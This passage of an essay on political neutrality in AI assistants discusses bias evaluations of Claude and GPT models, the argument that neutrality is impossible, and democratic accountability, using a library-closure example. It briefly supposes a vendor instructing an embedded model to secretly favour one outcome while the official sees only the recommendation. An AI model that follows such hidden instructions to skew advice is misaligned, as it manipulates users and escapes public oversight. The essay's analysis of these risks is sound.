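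Because a Claude model might favour Claude when grading, Anthropic had other models regrade some of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92 per cent of cases, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in 85 per cent. This makes a simple bias towards Claude less likely, but it does not show that the graders were right, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

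Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such an evasion is even-handed depends on what people want from an assistant, so more tests would not settle it.

The companies have since replaced the models in these tests. The news aggregator Tokenfeed says that Anthropic reported scores of 95 and 96 per cent for newer models before the 2026 American elections, but this is a second-hand account of another self-reported result.

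Independent research has instead measured how people perceive the models' answers. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, its political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly.

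His result does not contradict Anthropic's, because a model can help both sides equally well when they ask for arguments and still seem slanted when it answers in its own words. Perceptions of slant are a good guide to whether people trust an assistant but a less reliable one to whether it is biased, because some readers will mistake an unwelcome fact for a political opinion.

None of this work is likely to detect the value judgement in the library case. Applied to that case, Anthropic's test would compare an essay in favour of closing X with one in favour of closing Y. An assistant could write both equally well and still answer by counting visits whenever a council asked which branch to close. A survey of users would probably miss the problem too, since few people would see a political slant in a sentence about visits.

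### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no test could ever find a fully neutral assistant. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument has theoretical and technical parts:

1. On any political topic, it is impossible to avoid taking some kind of position, and the ideal of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance.
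2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also political views.
3. Doing nothing implicitly favours whichever side is stronger.
4. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
5. Developers build models from text and human ratings that contain biases, and a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer on a given occasion.
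6. So true political neutrality in AI is unattainable.

The argument that an assistant cannot be neutral rests mainly on the first three steps. The fourth is about verification, and an assistant might be neutral even if nobody can verify it. The fifth describes current methods, which may improve.

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Applied to the library question, these might look as follows:

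| Level | Technique | What the council would get |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | No answer |
| One answer | Avoidance | A description of both branches but no recommendation |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The case for counting visits and the case for counting people cut off |
| One answer | Output transparency | A recommendation to close X, with a note that it puts access before use |
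| One assistant | Uniform neutrality | The answer that a council of any other party would get |
| One assistant | Reflective neutrality | An answer based on the council's own political outlook |
| One assistant | System transparency | A published account of the assistant's usual leanings |
| All assistants | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings |

Each technique has drawbacks. An assistant that gives every council the same answer may give them all the same biased answer, while one that reflects each council's outlook may reinforce its prejudices. No assistant can do both when the councils' outlooks call for different answers. Avoidance can also fail, because users may read a purely factual answer as a recommendation. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told only that the current share is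 30 per cent. Even if that is true, the user could easily take it as an endorsement of 30 per cent.

They also tried their framework on several models that are now old, and the results show how much such a test depends on the testers' judgement. In one part, they wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer questions about them directly. GPT-4o did so in 64.6 per cent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent and avoided the question in 16.7 per cent. Those responses are faults only if the declaration's rights are not something reasonable people disagree about. The researchers themselves call their desired answers subjective.

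On ordinary political opinions, where the researchers wanted a range of views, GPT-4o gave a range 99.3 per cent of the time, while the Chinese model R1 took a side in about a fifth of its answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample, with an agreement rate of 75 per cent.

Fisher and colleagues consider the reply that one form of neutrality may be possible. A policy is neutral in its justification if the case for it does not depend on one way of life being better than another. For example, a council might keep a library accessible to everyone because everyone pays for it, not because reading is better than football. A developer could try to defend an assistant's defaults in the same way. The researchers accept that this defense may work for people who share certain values, such as tolerance.

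The first three steps show that nobody can be neutral between all possible views, but few users need that. A football referee is not neutral about whether players should follow the rules, yet she can be neutral between the two teams. Similarly, an assistant can be neutral between two councillors who disagree about *k* if it gives both the same figures and shows them how the answer depends on the weight. The second and third steps don't apply to it, because it has neither taken a position halfway between them nor done nothing.

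But an assistant can be neutral only on the disagreements that someone has thought to include. The same answer is not neutral towards a third councillor who thinks the main harm is to the staff who would lose their jobs, because the calculation leaves them out.

### An official and an assistant

A city official choosing between the number of visits and the number of people cut off would face much the same problem as the assistant. But she answers to an elected council, and Simon relied on that control when he let officials make some value judgements.

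An assistant takes instructions from the company that trained it, any business that has built a product on it, and the user. Residents who lose their library elected the council, but not either company. They keep some control if the councillors choose the measure of harm themselves, but lose it if the council uses the assistant's default measure without noticing.

The companies' procedures for choosing defaults are fairly open but not democratic. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, and that public feedback has led to many changes. Anthropic makes final decisions on safety and oversight through its official decision-making processes. Outsiders can read both companies' documents and object to them, but they cannot vote out the people who approve them.

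Governments can still regulate the companies or refuse to buy from them. Customers can switch, but this gives them little control, since few councils will choose an assistant for the way it counts library users. Simon could answer Waldo's question about what makes authority legitimate by pointing to an elected legislature. A developer that sets the default measure of harm for thousands of councils cannot point to a comparable source of authority. Waldo's question therefore seems harder to answer for assistants than it was for officials, though this too is an inference from what he wrote.

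An assistant's instructions are also easier to hide than a council's instructions to its officials, which are normally on record. Anthropic allows businesses that build on Claude to turn off its balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example in a debate-practice tool. Businesses that connect to Claude directly can also configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. OpenAI has promised never to use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity, but the promise covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. Suppose a software firm sells the council a planning tool and has instructed the model inside it to favour whichever branch has more visits. The officer would see only the recommendation. The federal memorandum lets agencies ask vendors for such hidden instructions, but a city would have to write that request into its own contract.

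The number of users also matters. If 1,000 councils asked their own officials which library to close, some officials would count visits and others would count people cut off. Neighbouring councils could compare the results and see that there was a choice to make. If all 1,000 asked the same assistant, its default could push them all in the same direction. Anthropic similarly says that Claude's answers are more like policies than individual choices, and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. That may produce a better answer for most of them, but a company's model would still be setting something like a public policy on libraries that no legislature has debated.

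Complaints are unlikely to correct this. The federal memorandum requires agencies to let their staff report answers that break its principles, but an officer who doesn't realise that the assistant chose a measure won't know there is anything to report, just as a farmer who never learns that the claims office put urban claims first won't know to complain.

However, an assistant is easier to examine than an official in one respect. A researcher can ask it the library question hundreds of times, changing only one figure, whereas an official would lose patience. She could raise the number of isolated users at Y from 500 until the recommendation switches from closing Y to closing X. If it switches at 1,500, the assistant is treating 1,000 more people cut off as equal to 10,000 more lost visits, so its answers imply a *k* of 10. The council could then compare that weight with the one its own members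 would choose.
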